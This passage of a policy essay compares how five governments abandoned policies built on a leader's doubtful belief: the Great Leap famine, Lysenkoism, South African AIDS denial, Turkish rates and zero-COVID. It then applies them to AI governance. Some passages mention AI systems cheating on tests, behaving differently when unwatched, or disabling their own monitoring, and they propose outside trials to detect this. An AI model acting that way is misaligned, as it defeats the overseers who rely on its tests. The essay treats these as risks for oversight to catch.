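China might have had a famine under any leader who used the same system for collecting grain. The economists Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) make the best case for this view in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*. (Xin Meng is not the Meng who compared Tanzania and Guinea.) They found that the countryside as a whole had enough food to prevent mass death, and that millions starved because the food was unevenly distributed between places. After procurement, the 1959 harvest left rural areas with about 2,329 calories per person per day. They estimated that people needed 804 calories to stay alive and 1,871 for heavy work and healthy child development.

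Meng and colleagues also found that death rates were higher in places that grew more food per person, but only in the famine years. Because officials had falsified harvest figures, the researchers also estimated food production from weather, soil, land area and population. The pattern held at the county level when they counted how many people born around the famine were still alive in 1990, a number that officials in 1960 could not have falsified.

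They explain it by the way the state decided how much grain to take. It set each region's quota in advance, based on past harvests, and could not easily adjust it when the actual harvest came in. It also took a larger share from productive regions, because it aimed to take everything above what peasants needed in order to work. If *E* is the expected harvest per person, *A* the actual harvest and *R* the ration the state means to leave, the state takes *E* − *R*, so the peasants keep

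*A* − (*E* − *R*) = *R* − (*E* − *A*)

The peasants therefore bear any shortfall in full. When harvests fall by the same percentage everywhere, the more productive district loses more kilograms of grain and ends up with less food than the less productive one. The following example uses invented numbers and assumes a ration of 200 kilograms of grain per person per year and a 15% fall in the harvest.

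| Kilograms of grain per person | Productive district | Poor district |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 | 250 |
| Taken by the state | 200 | 50 |
| Actual harvest | 340 | 212.5 |
| Left for peasants | 140 | 162.5 |
| Left if the state expects a harvest one-fifth larger | 60 | 112.5 |

The inflexible quota rule alone leaves people in the productive district with about 1,400 calories a day, which causes hunger but not mass starvation. If boastful reports also lead the state to expect a harvest one-fifth larger, those people get only about 590 calories, less than Meng and colleagues think they need to survive. In this example, the boasts would do no harm if the state could adjust its quota to the actual harvest.

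Meng and colleagues calculate that the rule explains 32–43% of the deaths. Kasahara and Li, using a different method, estimate that 27% fewer people would have died in 1960 under the 1957 procurement policy. Both results support the view that institutions mattered a great deal.

However, the rule may have been flexible before the Leap. Fan and colleagues compared changes in harvests with changes in procurement each year from 1954 to 1962. In every year except 1959 and 1960, provinces with worse harvests gave up less grain. After floods in 1954, for example, the state cut procurement in Hubei from 1.95 million tons to 1.5 million and sent the province 0.45 million tons from elsewhere. Kasahara and Li likewise found that procurement was more rigid during the Leap than in other years. Fan and colleagues conclude that procurement stopped responding to harvests because the central government no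 longer knew how large they were. Their paper is a preliminary draft, and Meng and colleagues say their own explanation holds throughout the 1950s and 1960s. But the two accounts are compatible if the system was always somewhat rigid and the Leap made it much more so.

Later events also count against blaming the procurement system alone. China kept much the same system after the famine, though the state's share of the harvest fell from a peak of almost 30% to about 10% by 1965. Harvests per person fell by 5–10% several times in later decades, and no famine followed. The 15% fall in 1959 was the largest, and according to Kasahara and Li, much of it came from a cut Mao had proposed in the area sown with grain.

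Famines in other planned economies fit the institutional explanation, but they cannot separate the effects of central planning from those of personal rule. Meng and colleagues write that more than 60% of famine deaths in the twentieth century happened in countries without markets for food, including those in the Soviet famine of 1932–33 and the North Korean famine of the 1990s. But the Soviet Union and North Korea were also under personal rule, by Joseph Stalin and Kim Jong Il. China's own planners, Zhou and Chen, offer a better comparison because they ran the same system as Mao and wanted to go more slowly. A China led by either of them would probably have had lower steel targets, more farmers and more land under grain.

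Mao's beliefs therefore seem to have been the larger cause. They reduced the harvest and led the state to expect a much larger one. The planning system made the resulting shortage far deadlier, and he could not have done so much damage in a country where farmers owned their grain. His power over the party helps explain how he could replace the earlier voluntary cooperatives with compulsory communes.

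There is still some dispute about how much Mao knew. Fan and colleagues argue that he did not know how bad the famine was. They reason that letting millions of peasants die would have undermined his own support, and that he did eventually reverse course. But they acknowledge that a few reports of grain shortages reached the central government in 1959, and that it told local officials to find their own solutions. When the officials later reported that they had dealt with the problem, the government believed them. So Mao's ignorance was partly a result of how his government treated bad news.

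### How the Leap ended

The government began to respond in the summer of 1960. It sent workers back to their villages, cut food rations in the cities and dropped some of the most extreme forms of collective farming. But it still exported about 2.7 million tons of grain that year, while state granaries held about 16.5 million tons.

In late October 1960, Mao learned of mass deaths in Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where at least a million people had died between October 1959 and April 1960. Local leaders had tried to hide the famine and stopped refugees from leaving. Mao sent colleagues to investigate other regions and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and report back, which suggests he no longer trusted his officials. Early in 1961, Liu Shaoqi spent two months in his native Hunan and discovered how badly officials had exaggerated the harvests.

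The state then reversed most of the policy. It imported 5.81 million tons of grain in 1961, up from 66,000 the year before, and sent grain from its reserves to the countryside. It also took less grain from the villages and sent more workers home to farm. Households could again cook their own food and grow some of it on small plots. Average rural food supplies were lower in 1961 than at the height of the famine, according to Fan and colleagues, but far fewer people died because the government was sending relief.

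This change came after Mao and his colleagues received information they believed. No court, vote or committee forced it on him. "Reversal time", the time between the first serious expert warning against a policy and its abandonment, was about a year and a half, counting from Peng's letter in July 1959 to the relief effort of early 1961. Peng was a soldier, so Chen Yun's letter to Mao about steel in May 1959 may be a better starting point, making it about twenty months. Counting from Zhou and Chen's warnings in 1956 makes it nearly five years, though they were then objecting to the general pace of growth, not to the Leap itself.

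Mao's authority suffered. Party members criticised him more openly, especially at the conference of January 1962, and Fan and colleagues write that Liu largely sidelined him afterwards. But he remained party chairman, and Peng remained in disgrace even though Liu admitted that he had been right on many points. Later in 1962, Mao stopped provinces from allowing households to farm land under contract, a method that had helped some areas recover. In 1966, he launched the Cultural Revolution and removed Liu from power. Red Guards persecuted Peng brutally, and he died in 1974. The party did not seriously try to limit its leader's power until after Mao's death.

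### The Great Leap and decisions about AI

A ruler who is enthusiastic about AI could make bolder claims than Qian's article did. Researchers disagree about how capable AI systems will become and how easy they will be to control, so a ruler can always find a distinguished scientist who supports the hopeful view. An estimate of what is possible in principle could then become a target with a deadline, as Qian's did. A ruler could guard against this by asking people who have worked directly with the systems to test the claim, as experienced farmers could have tested close planting, and by letting them publish the result.

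Mao treated Peng's criticism as an attempt to take power, and a nervous ruler could take an AI engineer's warning the same way. The critic is also likely to see only part of the danger. Peng complained about false reports without mentioning famine, and an engineer might report that a system had cheated on a few tests without knowing whether it could escape human control. A government that waited for proof of the larger danger would dismiss both warnings.

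Mao's beliefs about farming could do nationwide harm only if officials imposed them on hundreds of thousands of villages. But only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so a ruler's mistaken belief that a model is safe could lead to its release without provincial leaders competing to please the ruler. Deploying AI in government is more like the Leap. If a ruler promoted governors for replacing officials with AI systems, the governors would have a reason to replace too many and hide the failures. This could lead to a passive loss of control.

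Local officials and peasants knew the reported yields were false because they could see the fields. Honest reporting would have been enough to correct Mao. Even the developers of an advanced AI system may not know whether it will behave safely once it has more power, so protecting people who tell the truth might not produce the right answer. But foreign researchers can test many AI models themselves, while almost no outsiders could visit a Chinese commune freely in 1960.

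China could also end the famine because it had grain in its warehouses and could buy more abroad. Farming recovered within a few years, though the deaths could not be undone. A government could recover similarly from a mistake about AI only if it acted before a strict loss of control, and taking eighteen months to reverse course might be far too slow.

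## Four other policies built on a leader's belief, and what ended them

Mao gave up the Great Leap within two years of the first serious warnings against it. Four other governments acted on a leader's doubtful belief about a technical subject, and some took much longer to stop. Soviet leaders backed a false theory of heredity for more than thirty years. South Africa's president doubted that HIV causes AIDS, and Turkey's president thought that high interest rates cause inflation. China's leader kept trying to eliminate COVID-19 after the virus had become too contagious to contain.

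### Lysenko and Soviet genetics

In the late 1920s, Stalin forced Soviet peasants into collective farms, which led to an agricultural crisis and then hunger. The government wanted a quick remedy from its scientists. Trofim Lysenko, a young agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, offered one called vernalisation. Hard frosts often killed winter wheat, so he proposed chilling the seeds and sowing them in spring. Vernalisation is a real effect that researchers had studied since the nineteenth century, but nobody had found that it raised yields. Lysenko also believed that the treatment changed the plants' heredity, so that a farmer could "retrain" a crop. Geneticists already knew this was false.

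*Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) traces the first expert caution to 11 November 1929, when four leading plant scientists told an agricultural newspaper that vernalisation was promising but should be tested thoroughly before farms adopted it widely. The government ignored them and in 1931 ordered farms to start using it immediately. By 1935, farms had found it very laborious and sometimes harmful, because fewer of the treated seeds germinated. Lysenko blamed enemies, an explanation that appealed to Stalin, who had already begun his policy of terror.

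Lysenko survived his failures by making new promises. Geneticists said they could produce new crop varieties in four or five years, and he said two or three. In Soyfer's (2001) account, leading breeders insisted on at least twelve years and Lysenko claimed two and a half. A ruler who needed grain quickly had reason to prefer Lysenko's answer, and nobody could prove it wrong until the two and a half years were up.

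Scientists who disagreed risked prison or death. The authorities shot 12 of the 52 members of the national agricultural academy between 1936 and 1938. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's best-known plant geneticist, had collected seeds in about fifty countries and had helped Lysenko's early career. In 1939, Lysenko and an ally complained to the prime minister that Vavilov's public statements were anti-Soviet. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in 1943.

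Biologists tried again after the war. In April 1948, Yuri Zhdanov, the young head of the party's science section and the son of a Politburo member, gave a lecture criticising Lysenko for suppressing other approaches. *Rituals of Stalinist Culture at Work* (Kojevnikov, 1998) describes how Lysenko, who had not been invited, listened in secret. He then wrote to Stalin, presenting himself as a loyal scientist under attack, and later offered to resign as president of the agricultural academy. Stalin took his side, and Zhdanov had to write a letter of repentance, which Pravda published.

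Zhdanov could not have known how firmly Stalin had already decided. In October 1947, Stalin had told Lysenko in a private letter that Lysenko's was the only scientific approach to biology. Stalin believed living things pass on traits they acquire during their lives. He also needed good news, because another famine had just killed about two million people. Late in 1946 he had given Lysenko 200 grams of seed from a branching variety of wheat. Lysenko promised it would yield 15,000 kilograms per hectare, while ordinary wheat yielded 700 to 800. Earlier attempts to grow branching wheat on farms had failed.

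Lysenko announced his victory at a meeting of the academy that opened on 31 July 1948, in an address Stalin had edited. The historian Kirill Rossianov studied the manuscript and found that, beside a claim that all science serves a social class, Stalin had written "Ha-ha-ha" and asked about mathematics. Only 8 of the 56 speakers defended genetics. On the last day, Lysenko revealed that the party's Central Committee had approved his report, and three of the eight recanted at once. Iosif Rapoport was the only one of the eight who never recanted, and the party expelled him. That autumn, universities dismissed 127 teachers, including 66 professors. By one estimate, several thousand people in total lost jobs or leading posts. Officials also destroyed textbooks and laboratory strains.

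Lysenko's ideas also did damage in China, where close planting during the Great Leap Forward drew on his theory. His effect on Soviet harvests is harder to measure, because collectivisation, drought and war also reduced them.

Kojevnikov thinks that the Lysenko affair gives a misleading picture of Stalin's rule over science. The party ran five such public "discussions" between 1947 and 1951, and the others did less obvious damage. Rival scholars often started the quarrels and competed to win politicians over. In linguistics, Nikolai Marr's followers had held a monopoly since about 1930 by presenting his theory as Marxist. On 10 April 1950, leaders of the Georgian republic introduced Stalin to Arnold Chikobava, one of Marr's few remaining open opponents. Stalin asked him to write down his objections, and Pravda printed them in May. In June, Stalin attacked Marr's school in Pravda for suppressing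 criticism, and the school's leaders lost their administrative posts.

Stalin ended a twenty-year monopoly in about ten weeks, the kind of speed that defenders of concentrated authority have in mind. But Chikobava got to meet Stalin only because the Georgian party leaders supported him. Vavilov had no comparable protector, and Stalin already agreed with his opponent.

In 1952, Stalin allowed a botanical journal to criticise Lysenko, but Stalin died the following March, and Lysenko won over Khrushchev with new promises of higher yields. In 1955, more than 300 scientists signed a letter asking the party leadership to end Lysenko's domination of biology. The signatories included Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich, who had helped build the atomic bomb. Lysenko lost the presidency of the academy but remained Khrushchev's personal adviser. He lost government support only when Khrushchev's colleagues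 removed Khrushchev from power in October 1964. Even then, Lysenko's followers kept many university posts, and the man who had chaired the 1948 meeting ran the academy from 1965 to 1978.

### Why physics escaped

Soviet philosophers also attacked modern physics. They called relativity and quantum mechanics "idealist", meaning that the theories seemed to deny that matter exists independently of the mind. Osservatorio Balcani e Caucaso's *Stalin, the big bang and quantum physics* reports that organisers invited 600 physicists to a 1949 conference meant to reject both theories, but the conference never took place.

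The usual explanation is the atomic bomb. In a widely told story, Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief in charge of the bomb project, asked its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, about purging the two theories, and Kurchatov replied that the bomb depended on them. Several historians accept the general point. *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism* (1999) connects the physicists' resistance to the history of Soviet nuclear weapons, and Borinskaya and colleagues write that only the military importance of nuclear research stopped the conference.

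The historian David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, describes in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* how a party group came to investigate Lev Altshuler, a physicist at the weapons laboratory who had openly criticised Lysenko. Khariton told Beria that the laboratory needed Altshuler. Beria asked, "You really need him?" When Khariton said yes, Beria left Altshuler alone.

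But the bomb does not fully explain why physics was spared. Kojevnikov argues from archival documents that the conference was cancelled because of a quiet intrigue. Dmitrii Shepilov, a senior propaganda official, and possibly Sergei Vavilov, the president of the Academy of Sciences and Nikolai's brother, persuaded the party that it was badly prepared. Physicists at Moscow University had been using the event to attack better-placed rivals in the Academy. Physics had also survived a similar attack in the 1930s, before anyone knew that a bomb was possible. A review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books attributes that earlier escape to the courage of a few physicists and the absence of an ambitious charlatan like Lysenko among them. Nor did the bomb prevent every attack. Time reported that physicists, whom the party had left alone while it needed a bomb, now had to follow the party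 line too.

Still, the contrast with genetics suggests that a quick, unmistakable test can protect experts. Beria could not judge physics and did not trust physicists. When they started the first experimental reactor in 1946, he asked how he could be sure it was working. At the first bomb test, on 29 August 1949, he asked a scientist who had watched the American tests of 1946 whether this one looked the same. Beria could see whether the bomb exploded, and the scientists could hardly have blamed a failure on saboteurs, as one could with crops on distant farms. They believed their lives depended on the result.

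Farming has a test too, the yearly harvest. But Lysenko rejected statistics and reported successes that other people could not reproduce, and people could blame a bad harvest on the weather, lazy peasants or enemies. Farming had no single visible event that would settle the question and that nobody with a stake in the answer could fake, and this seems to have mattered.

Protection also began before the test. The party cancelled the physics conference scheduled for March 1949, five months before the bomb exploded, when the project had already missed its original target of 1947. Like Lysenko, the physicists had promised something they had not yet delivered, but the Americans had already shown at Hiroshima that an atomic bomb could be built, and Stalin wanted one more than almost anything else. Holloway says Beria protected Jewish scientists because "they were useful—until they proved they weren't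 useful." This kind of protection covers people who build what the ruler wants, and a scientist whose work consists of warnings has nothing similar to offer.

The physicists' success did help them give warnings later. In March 1954, Kurchatov and other leading scientists told the government that a war fought with hydrogen bombs could end all life on earth, and Holloway thinks the leaders understood. Khrushchev said he had been unable to sleep after his first briefing on nuclear weapons. Yet he kept taking Lysenko's advice about crops for another ten years, so a ruler who listens to experts in one field may ignore them in another.

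### Mbeki and AIDS drugs

Thabo Mbeki became president of South Africa in June 1999, when roughly one South African in ten had HIV. Doctors already knew that the drug AZT could greatly reduce transmission of the virus from mother to baby, and that combinations of antiretroviral drugs could keep patients alive. But Mbeki came to doubt that HIV was the main cause of AIDS. In October 1999, he told the upper house of parliament that AZT was dangerously toxic. In 2000, he appointed an advisory panel that included both mainstream scientists and people who denied that HIV causes AIDS.

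In July 2000, more than 5,000 scientists and doctors signed the Durban Declaration, published in Nature, which described the evidence that HIV causes AIDS as clear and exhaustive. Mbeki's spokesman suggested the document belonged in the dustbin. Mbeki instead stressed poverty, which does make AIDS worse, and saw racist ideas about Africans in the standard account of how the disease spread. He was also right that drug companies charged prices that poor countries could not afford. But high prices did not explain his government's reluctance to use nevirapine, a cheap drug that halved transmission from mother to baby. Its manufacturer offered to supply it free for five years.

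Mbeki's health minister, Manto Tshabalala-Msimang, limited nevirapine to two trial sites in each province and publicly recommended garlic and beetroot to people with HIV. Parliament did little to stop her. Mbeki's party, the African National Congress, held almost two-thirds of the seats, and South African members of parliament are elected from party lists, so a member who rebelled could easily lose their career. A democratic leader can gain some of the power that a personalist ruler has over colleagues in this way.

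The courts were harder to control. In August 2001, the Treatment Action Campaign, a group of patients and activists, sued the government over the limits on nevirapine. It won in the High Court that December. On 5 July 2002, the Constitutional Court ordered the government to remove the restrictions and let public hospitals prescribe the drug where doctors thought it necessary. The constitution gives everyone a right of access to health care and requires the government to take reasonable steps to provide it, so the judges asked only whether withholding the drug was reasonable and did not have to decide what causes AIDS.

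The case covered mothers and babies, and adults with AIDS had to wait longer for treatment. After more protests, and with an election approaching, the cabinet ordered a national treatment plan in August 2003 and adopted it that November. Mbeki's party replaced him as its leader in December 2007 and forced him out of the presidency in September 2008. He had lost a power struggle with Jacob Zuma, and a judge had suggested that the government had interfered in Zuma's prosecution, a finding that a higher court later overturned. AIDS was not the main reason for his removal, but the new president immediately replaced Tshabalala-Msimang with Barbara Hogan, who said plainly that HIV causes AIDS.

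Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated in 2008 that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005, and that 35,000 babies were born with HIV as a result. They compared the number of people South Africa treated with the number it could feasibly have treated, using Botswana and Namibia as a guide. The economist Nicoli Nattrass compared the country with its Western Cape province, which defied national policy and introduced the drugs sooner, and estimated 343,000 avoidable deaths between 1999 and 2007.

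Both estimates depend on how fast a poor health service could have grown. Botswana had fewer than two million people and generous foreign donors, so it is an imperfect guide to a country of more than forty million. A president with orthodox views might also have moved slowly because of the cost. The Western Cape comparison is more convincing on this point, since the province worked under the same constitution and national budget, though it was richer than most. Doctors there were treating patients years before the national plan began, which also shows the value of a local government that can refuse to follow a leader's mistake.

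### Erdoğan and interest rates

Most economists think that raising interest rates reduces inflation, because people borrow and spend less when loans cost more. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan believes that high rates cause inflation, and has said so for years. He argues partly that businesses pass on their borrowing costs in higher prices, and he has also cited Islamic teaching against interest.

In 2018, Turkey changed to a presidential system that let Erdoğan appoint and dismiss the central bank governor by decree. He dismissed Murat Çetinkaya in July 2019 after Çetinkaya refused to cut rates, and replaced his successor, Murat Uysal, in November 2020 after the lira had fallen sharply. The next governor, Naci Ağbal, raised the main rate from 17% to 19% on 18 March 2021, and Erdoğan dismissed him two days later. The new governor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, had written a newspaper column defending Erdoğan's theory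 that high interest rates cause inflation. He began cutting rates that September.

| Month | Main interest rate | Official annual inflation |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 19% | 19.3% |
| December 2021 | 14% | 36.1% |
| October 2022 | 10.5% | 85.5% |
| May 2023 | 8.5% | 39.6% |
| December 2023 | 42.5% | 64.8% |

If prices had kept rising at the October 2022 pace, a one-year loan at 10.5% would have repaid the lender only about 60% of its original purchasing power (1.105/1.855). The lira lost about 60% of its value against the dollar between September 2021 and early June 2023. Higher energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine caused some of the inflation, but the euro area faced the same shock and its inflation peaked below 11%. Erdoğan also replaced the head of the national statistics agency in January 2022. A group of independent Turkish economists estimated inflation at about twice the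 official figure.

Everyone in Turkey could see prices rising, and the government published an inflation figure every month. Few economic theories could be tested more quickly or clearly, yet the policy lasted twenty months after inflation passed 20%. Turkey therefore weakens the idea that a quick test is enough to protect expertise. Erdoğan could blame foreign speculators and his economy was still growing, so he could tolerate inflation for a while in a way that Stalin could not have tolerated a bomb that failed to explode.

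Erdoğan gave up the policy himself, with few alternatives left because Turkey had nearly exhausted its foreign currency reserves. After winning re-election on 28 May 2023, he appointed Mehmet Şimşek, a respected former finance minister, who said that Turkey had no choice but to return to rational policies. A new central bank governor, Hafize Gaye Erkan, raised the main interest rate to 15% in June and to 42.5% by December. Erdoğan told reporters that his opinion had not changed but that he had accepted the steps his finance minister wanted.

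That remark suggests that his belief was sincere, but an election may also explain the timing. Cheap loans kept businesses and consumers spending until the vote, and most of the harm came afterwards. An opportunist who had never believed the theory might have done much the same in 2022. He would have been less likely to dismiss Ağbal in March 2021, which caused an immediate run on the lira more than two years before the election.

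### Zero-COVID

Zero-COVID was a better policy than the others, at least at first. China sealed off Wuhan on 23 January 2020 and then stopped each new outbreak with mass testing, quarantine and local lockdowns. By the end of 2021, it had officially recorded fewer than 5,000 deaths, while the United States had recorded more than 800,000. At the American death rate, about 3.5 million people in China would have died. Project Syndicate's *China's Autocracy in Crisis* says that Xi presented the policy as proof that one-party states handle crises better than democracies.

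The case for the policy weakened once vaccines were available and more contagious variants appeared. In July 2021, Zhang Wenhong, a well-known infectious disease doctor in Shanghai, wrote that China would have to learn to live with the virus. Nationalists attacked him online, a former health minister criticised the idea in the party's newspaper, and his university investigated his doctoral thesis for plagiarism and then cleared him. New Zealand, which had also kept the virus out, abandoned elimination that October and used the time it had gained to vaccinate most of its adults.

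China had a much more specific warning in early 2022, when the Omicron variant killed more than 9,000 people in Hong Kong, a city of 7.4 million. Most of them were old and not fully vaccinated. The same death rate on the mainland would mean about 1.7 million deaths. In May, researchers at Fudan University and elsewhere estimated in Nature Medicine that an uncontrolled Omicron wave could kill about 1.55 million people in China. They also found that vaccinating the elderly and using antiviral drugs could prevent most of those deaths.

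The government continued with lockdowns. It confined most of Shanghai's 25 million people to their homes that spring, and some could not get enough food. In May, the party leadership promised to fight anyone who questioned the policy. Acemoglu, writing in Project Syndicate that October, called zero-COVID a costly and largely avoidable error. In late November, about a third of people over 80 had not completed a basic vaccine course, and 40% had received a booster.

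The policy ended quickly. Infections were already spreading beyond the government's control when a fire killed ten people in an apartment block in Ürümqi on 24 November. Many Chinese people blamed lockdown barriers for trapping the victims, and protests followed in several cities. On 7 December, the government dropped most of its restrictions. Local governments were also short of money after paying for repeated mass testing, so it is hard to say how much the protests influenced the decision. The government never publicly admitted that the policy was a mistake.

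Officials reported about 60,000 hospital deaths in the first five weeks. Hong Xiao and colleagues in Seattle estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in December and January, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 4.4 million. The range is wide because they had to infer national deaths from obituaries published by universities and internet searches for funeral services. The central estimate is about 1.3 deaths per thousand people, against more than 3 per thousand in the United States over the whole pandemic, so China probably still had a lower death rate.

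The worst error was therefore the failure to prepare for an exit from zero-COVID. If China had reopened in the same way in the summer of 2022, nearly as many old people might have died. A few months of determined vaccination before reopening would have saved many of them. Xi's public pride in the policy probably made such preparation harder, because an official who planned for its end was implying that it would end.

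### How long each reversal took

| Policy | First serious expert warning | Abandoned | Reversal time | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Leap Forward | May 1959, Chen Yun's letter on steel | Early 1961 | About 20 months | Mao believed reports of mass deaths |
| Lysenko's biology | November 1929, breeders ask for tests | October 1964 | About 35 years | Khrushchev's colleagues removed him |
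| AIDS drugs in South Africa | July 2000, Durban Declaration | November 2003, national treatment plan | 40 months | Court ruling, protests and cabinet pressure |
| Low interest rates in Turkey | March 2021, Ağbal raises rates and loses his job | June 2023 | 27 months | Erdoğan changed course after an election, with reserves almost gone |
| Zero-COVID | July 2021, Zhang's article | December 2022 | 16 months | Xi's government gave up as infections and protests spread |

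The starting dates are debatable. Correction took sixteen years in Soviet biology, counting from the 1948 meeting, and almost four in Turkey, counting from Çetinkaya's dismissal. In South Africa, mothers and babies got relief after 24 months, when the court ruled.

Three powerful rulers, Mao, Erdoğan and Xi, changed course faster than South Africa's democracy did, which counts against the claim that institutions always correct mistakes sooner. But those three reversals depended on the ruler giving way, and each ruler did so only after the damage had become enormous or he had almost run out of options. Mbeki never publicly renounced his doubts while in office, but the courts and his cabinet changed the policy. In the Soviet Union, where the leader would not give way, the policy changed only after a coup against him. Institutional checks seem to matter most when the leader is stubborn, because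 they limit how long the worst cases last.

Five cases cannot establish this, particularly since these became famous by going wrong. A ruler who quietly drops a bad idea after a week leaves little for historians to study, so the list probably makes rulers look slower to learn than they are. The list also omits mistakes that governments have not yet corrected, and including them would make the average reversal time longer. Because it leaves out leaders who were right to overrule experts, such as Nixon when he rejected the Joint Chiefs' advice on biological weapons, it cannot show how often a leader's unusual belief turns out to be wrong. Hindsight also makes the first warnings look clearer than they were, because experts warn against most large policies and many of those turn out well.

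### The pace of AI and the kind of warning it allows

AI capabilities grow quickly compared with the time any of these governments took to reverse course. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a system can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled about every three months since 2024. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of just over four months, using a stricter standard of 80% success. At one doubling every four months, the length would grow sixteenfold in the sixteen months that China took to abandon zero-COVID, and about a thousandfold in the forty months that South Africa took to reverse its policy. These figures are not a forecast, since the trend may slow, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours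 unreliable. But a government that took even sixteen months to act on a warning would probably be regulating systems that developers had already replaced.

Whether rulers listen to a warning about loss of control may depend on whether it resembles a bomb test or a dispute about genetics. Claims about what AI can do are often like the bomb test, because a minister can watch a system write a working program or break into a test computer, and a rival country's success shows that it can be done. Engineers who promise such results have the protection Kurchatov had, because the ruler needs them.

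Claims about control are closer to the genetics case. An engineer who warns that a system may escape oversight is predicting something that has not happened, and that may never happen if the government acts on the warning. Optimists can explain away each small incident as a badly designed experiment, as Lysenko explained away each poor harvest. A system could also pass every test and then behave differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching, so it might take a real loss of control to convince everyone.

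Some warnings could be made more like a bomb test, whose result is hard to dispute. Before an AI system is trained, a government and its critics could agree in writing what result would count as a danger sign, such as the system disabling its own monitoring in a controlled trial. Outside testers could then run the trial, so that the developer would not be reporting its own results. This would help if the ruler wants to know the answer, but Turkey's experience suggests it would help much less if the ruler can tolerate a bad result and blame someone else for it.

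South Africa's judges took another approach to a leader who rejected the evidence. They asked whether the government's conduct was reasonable given what doctors knew, without trying to settle the science or change Mbeki's mind. A court or regulator could treat AI similarly, by requiring whoever wants to release a powerful system to show reasonable grounds for thinking that people can control it. That places the burden of uncertainty on the person who wants to go ahead, but it works only where the leader obeys the court.

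## Checks on the leader and uncertain succession in China

South African judges could overrule Thabo Mbeki on AIDS drugs because his government obeyed them. In China, the Communist Party appoints the judges, so any check on Xi Jinping has to come from inside the party. After Mao Zedong died in 1976, his successors tried to create such checks. Xi has removed most of them or let them lapse, and he has not named a successor.

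### The rules built after Mao

Deng Xiaoping, China's leading figure after Mao, had good reason to fear one-man rule, because Mao had purged him twice. In 1980, Deng blamed the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution on a system that concentrated too much power and was "liable to give rise to arbitrary rule by individuals". *China in Xi's "New Era"* (Shirk, 2018) describes how Deng and his colleagues tried to prevent a repeat.

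Party leaders set five-year terms and compulsory retirement ages for officials. Nobody could hold the same post for more than two terms or stay at the same rank for more than three. The party handed much of economic policy to the State Council, the government's cabinet, and the party's ruling bodies began to meet regularly. The largest of these is the Central Committee, with about 200 full members. It formally elects the general secretary, the Politburo of about 25 people, and the smaller Standing Committee at the top. Under Hu Jintao, who led the party from 2002 to 2012, each member of the Standing Committee ran his own area of policy, and Hu was first among equals.

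The most important new practice was a planned handover, in which the party chose the next leader at least five years ahead and gave him time to learn the job. When Jiang Zemin retired as general secretary in 2002, he became the first ruler of a communist country to leave office without dying or falling to a coup. Hu gave up his posts in 2012 and 2013.

A planned handover helps correct a leader's mistakes because the successor is free to drop them. In an earlier example, a ruler had a 10% chance each year of giving up a mistaken policy, so the policy lasted ten years on average. If the same ruler adopts the policy on taking office, has to leave after ten years, and hands over to someone who always drops it, the average falls to about six and a half years. The gain is smaller if the new leader supports the policy, and leaders who choose their successors tend to choose people who agree with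 them.

### Why the rules did not bind Xi

Deng's written rules covered ordinary officials, but no document set a retirement age or a term limit for the general secretary or the Politburo. Leaders adjusted the unwritten rules to get rid of rivals. In 1997, Jiang set the Politburo's retirement age at 70, which removed Qiao Shi, but exempted himself although he was 71. In 2002, the party lowered the age to 68, which forced out the popular Li Ruihuan. Hu's advisers hoped he would write a two-term limit for the general secretary into the party's constitution, but he never did.

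On 11 March 2018, China's legislature, the National People's Congress, voted 2,958 to two to abolish the state constitution's two-term limit on the presidency. The presidency carries little power of its own, and no legal limit had ever prevented Xi from keeping his more important posts as head of the party and the armed forces. But since the 1990s one person had usually held all three posts, so the presidential limit indicated when the leader was likely to step down. Xi had already declined to promote a successor-in-training at the party congress of October 2017. Shirk reads the two decisions together as a declaration that he meant to stay indefinitely.

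Nobody outside the party could have enforced the old customs, because Deng had ruled out a Western separation of powers. Inside the party, the Central Committee elects the top leaders, but those same leaders appoint its members. Shirk compares the members with the cardinals who elect a pope. A cardinal keeps his vote until he is 80, whatever the pope thinks of him, while a Central Committee member who displeases the general secretary can lose everything. The committee also met only seven times in the five years before her article.

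Xi weakened this check further. In 2007 and 2012, Central Committee members held secret, advisory straw polls on who should lead, and Xi probably owed his own selection to the first. In 2017 he replaced the polls with interviews and conducted 57 of them himself. An official who prefers another leader may say so in a secret ballot but is unlikely to say so to Xi in person.

Circumstances also helped Xi. The 1989 Tiananmen Square protests had nearly split the leadership, and afterwards the party took back control of the ministries and gave Jiang all three top posts to strengthen him against rivals. Vietnam's communists, by contrast, divided the equivalent posts among several people. Jiang was 91 when Shirk wrote and Hu did not interfere, so no retired leader could restrain Xi.

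Collective leadership had also disappointed many people in China. Each bureaucracy had a patron on the Standing Committee, and the patrons avoided questioning one another for fear of splitting the party. Corruption spread and economic reform stalled. In 2012, the police chief of Chongqing fled to an American consulate with information about the possible role of the wife of his boss, Bo Xilai, in a murder. Bo, a Politburo member, had been openly campaigning for higher office, and neither Hu nor the Standing Committee had stopped him. Officials and the public therefore welcomed a more forceful leader. Defenders of concentrated authority have a fair point, since a collective leadership might have let a ministry with a powerful patron ignore a rule on AI safety.

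Shirk gives six reasons for the failure, and one country's history cannot show which mattered most. Jiang and Hu worked under the same unwritten customs and still retired, though Jiang held on to his military post until 2004, so Xi's ambition seems to have mattered as well as the weakness of the rules. Shirk also thought that disappointed politicians might resist Xi during his second term. Any such resistance did not stop him from taking a third term in October 2022, when he kept his ally Zhang Youxia in the Politburo at 72 while Li Keqiang, the premier, retired at 67. Rixin Wen, in *The Personalist Republic of China*, argues that Xi has also reduced the premier, once a counterweight to the party leader, to an administrative assistant.

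### The October 2026 plenum and the missing heir

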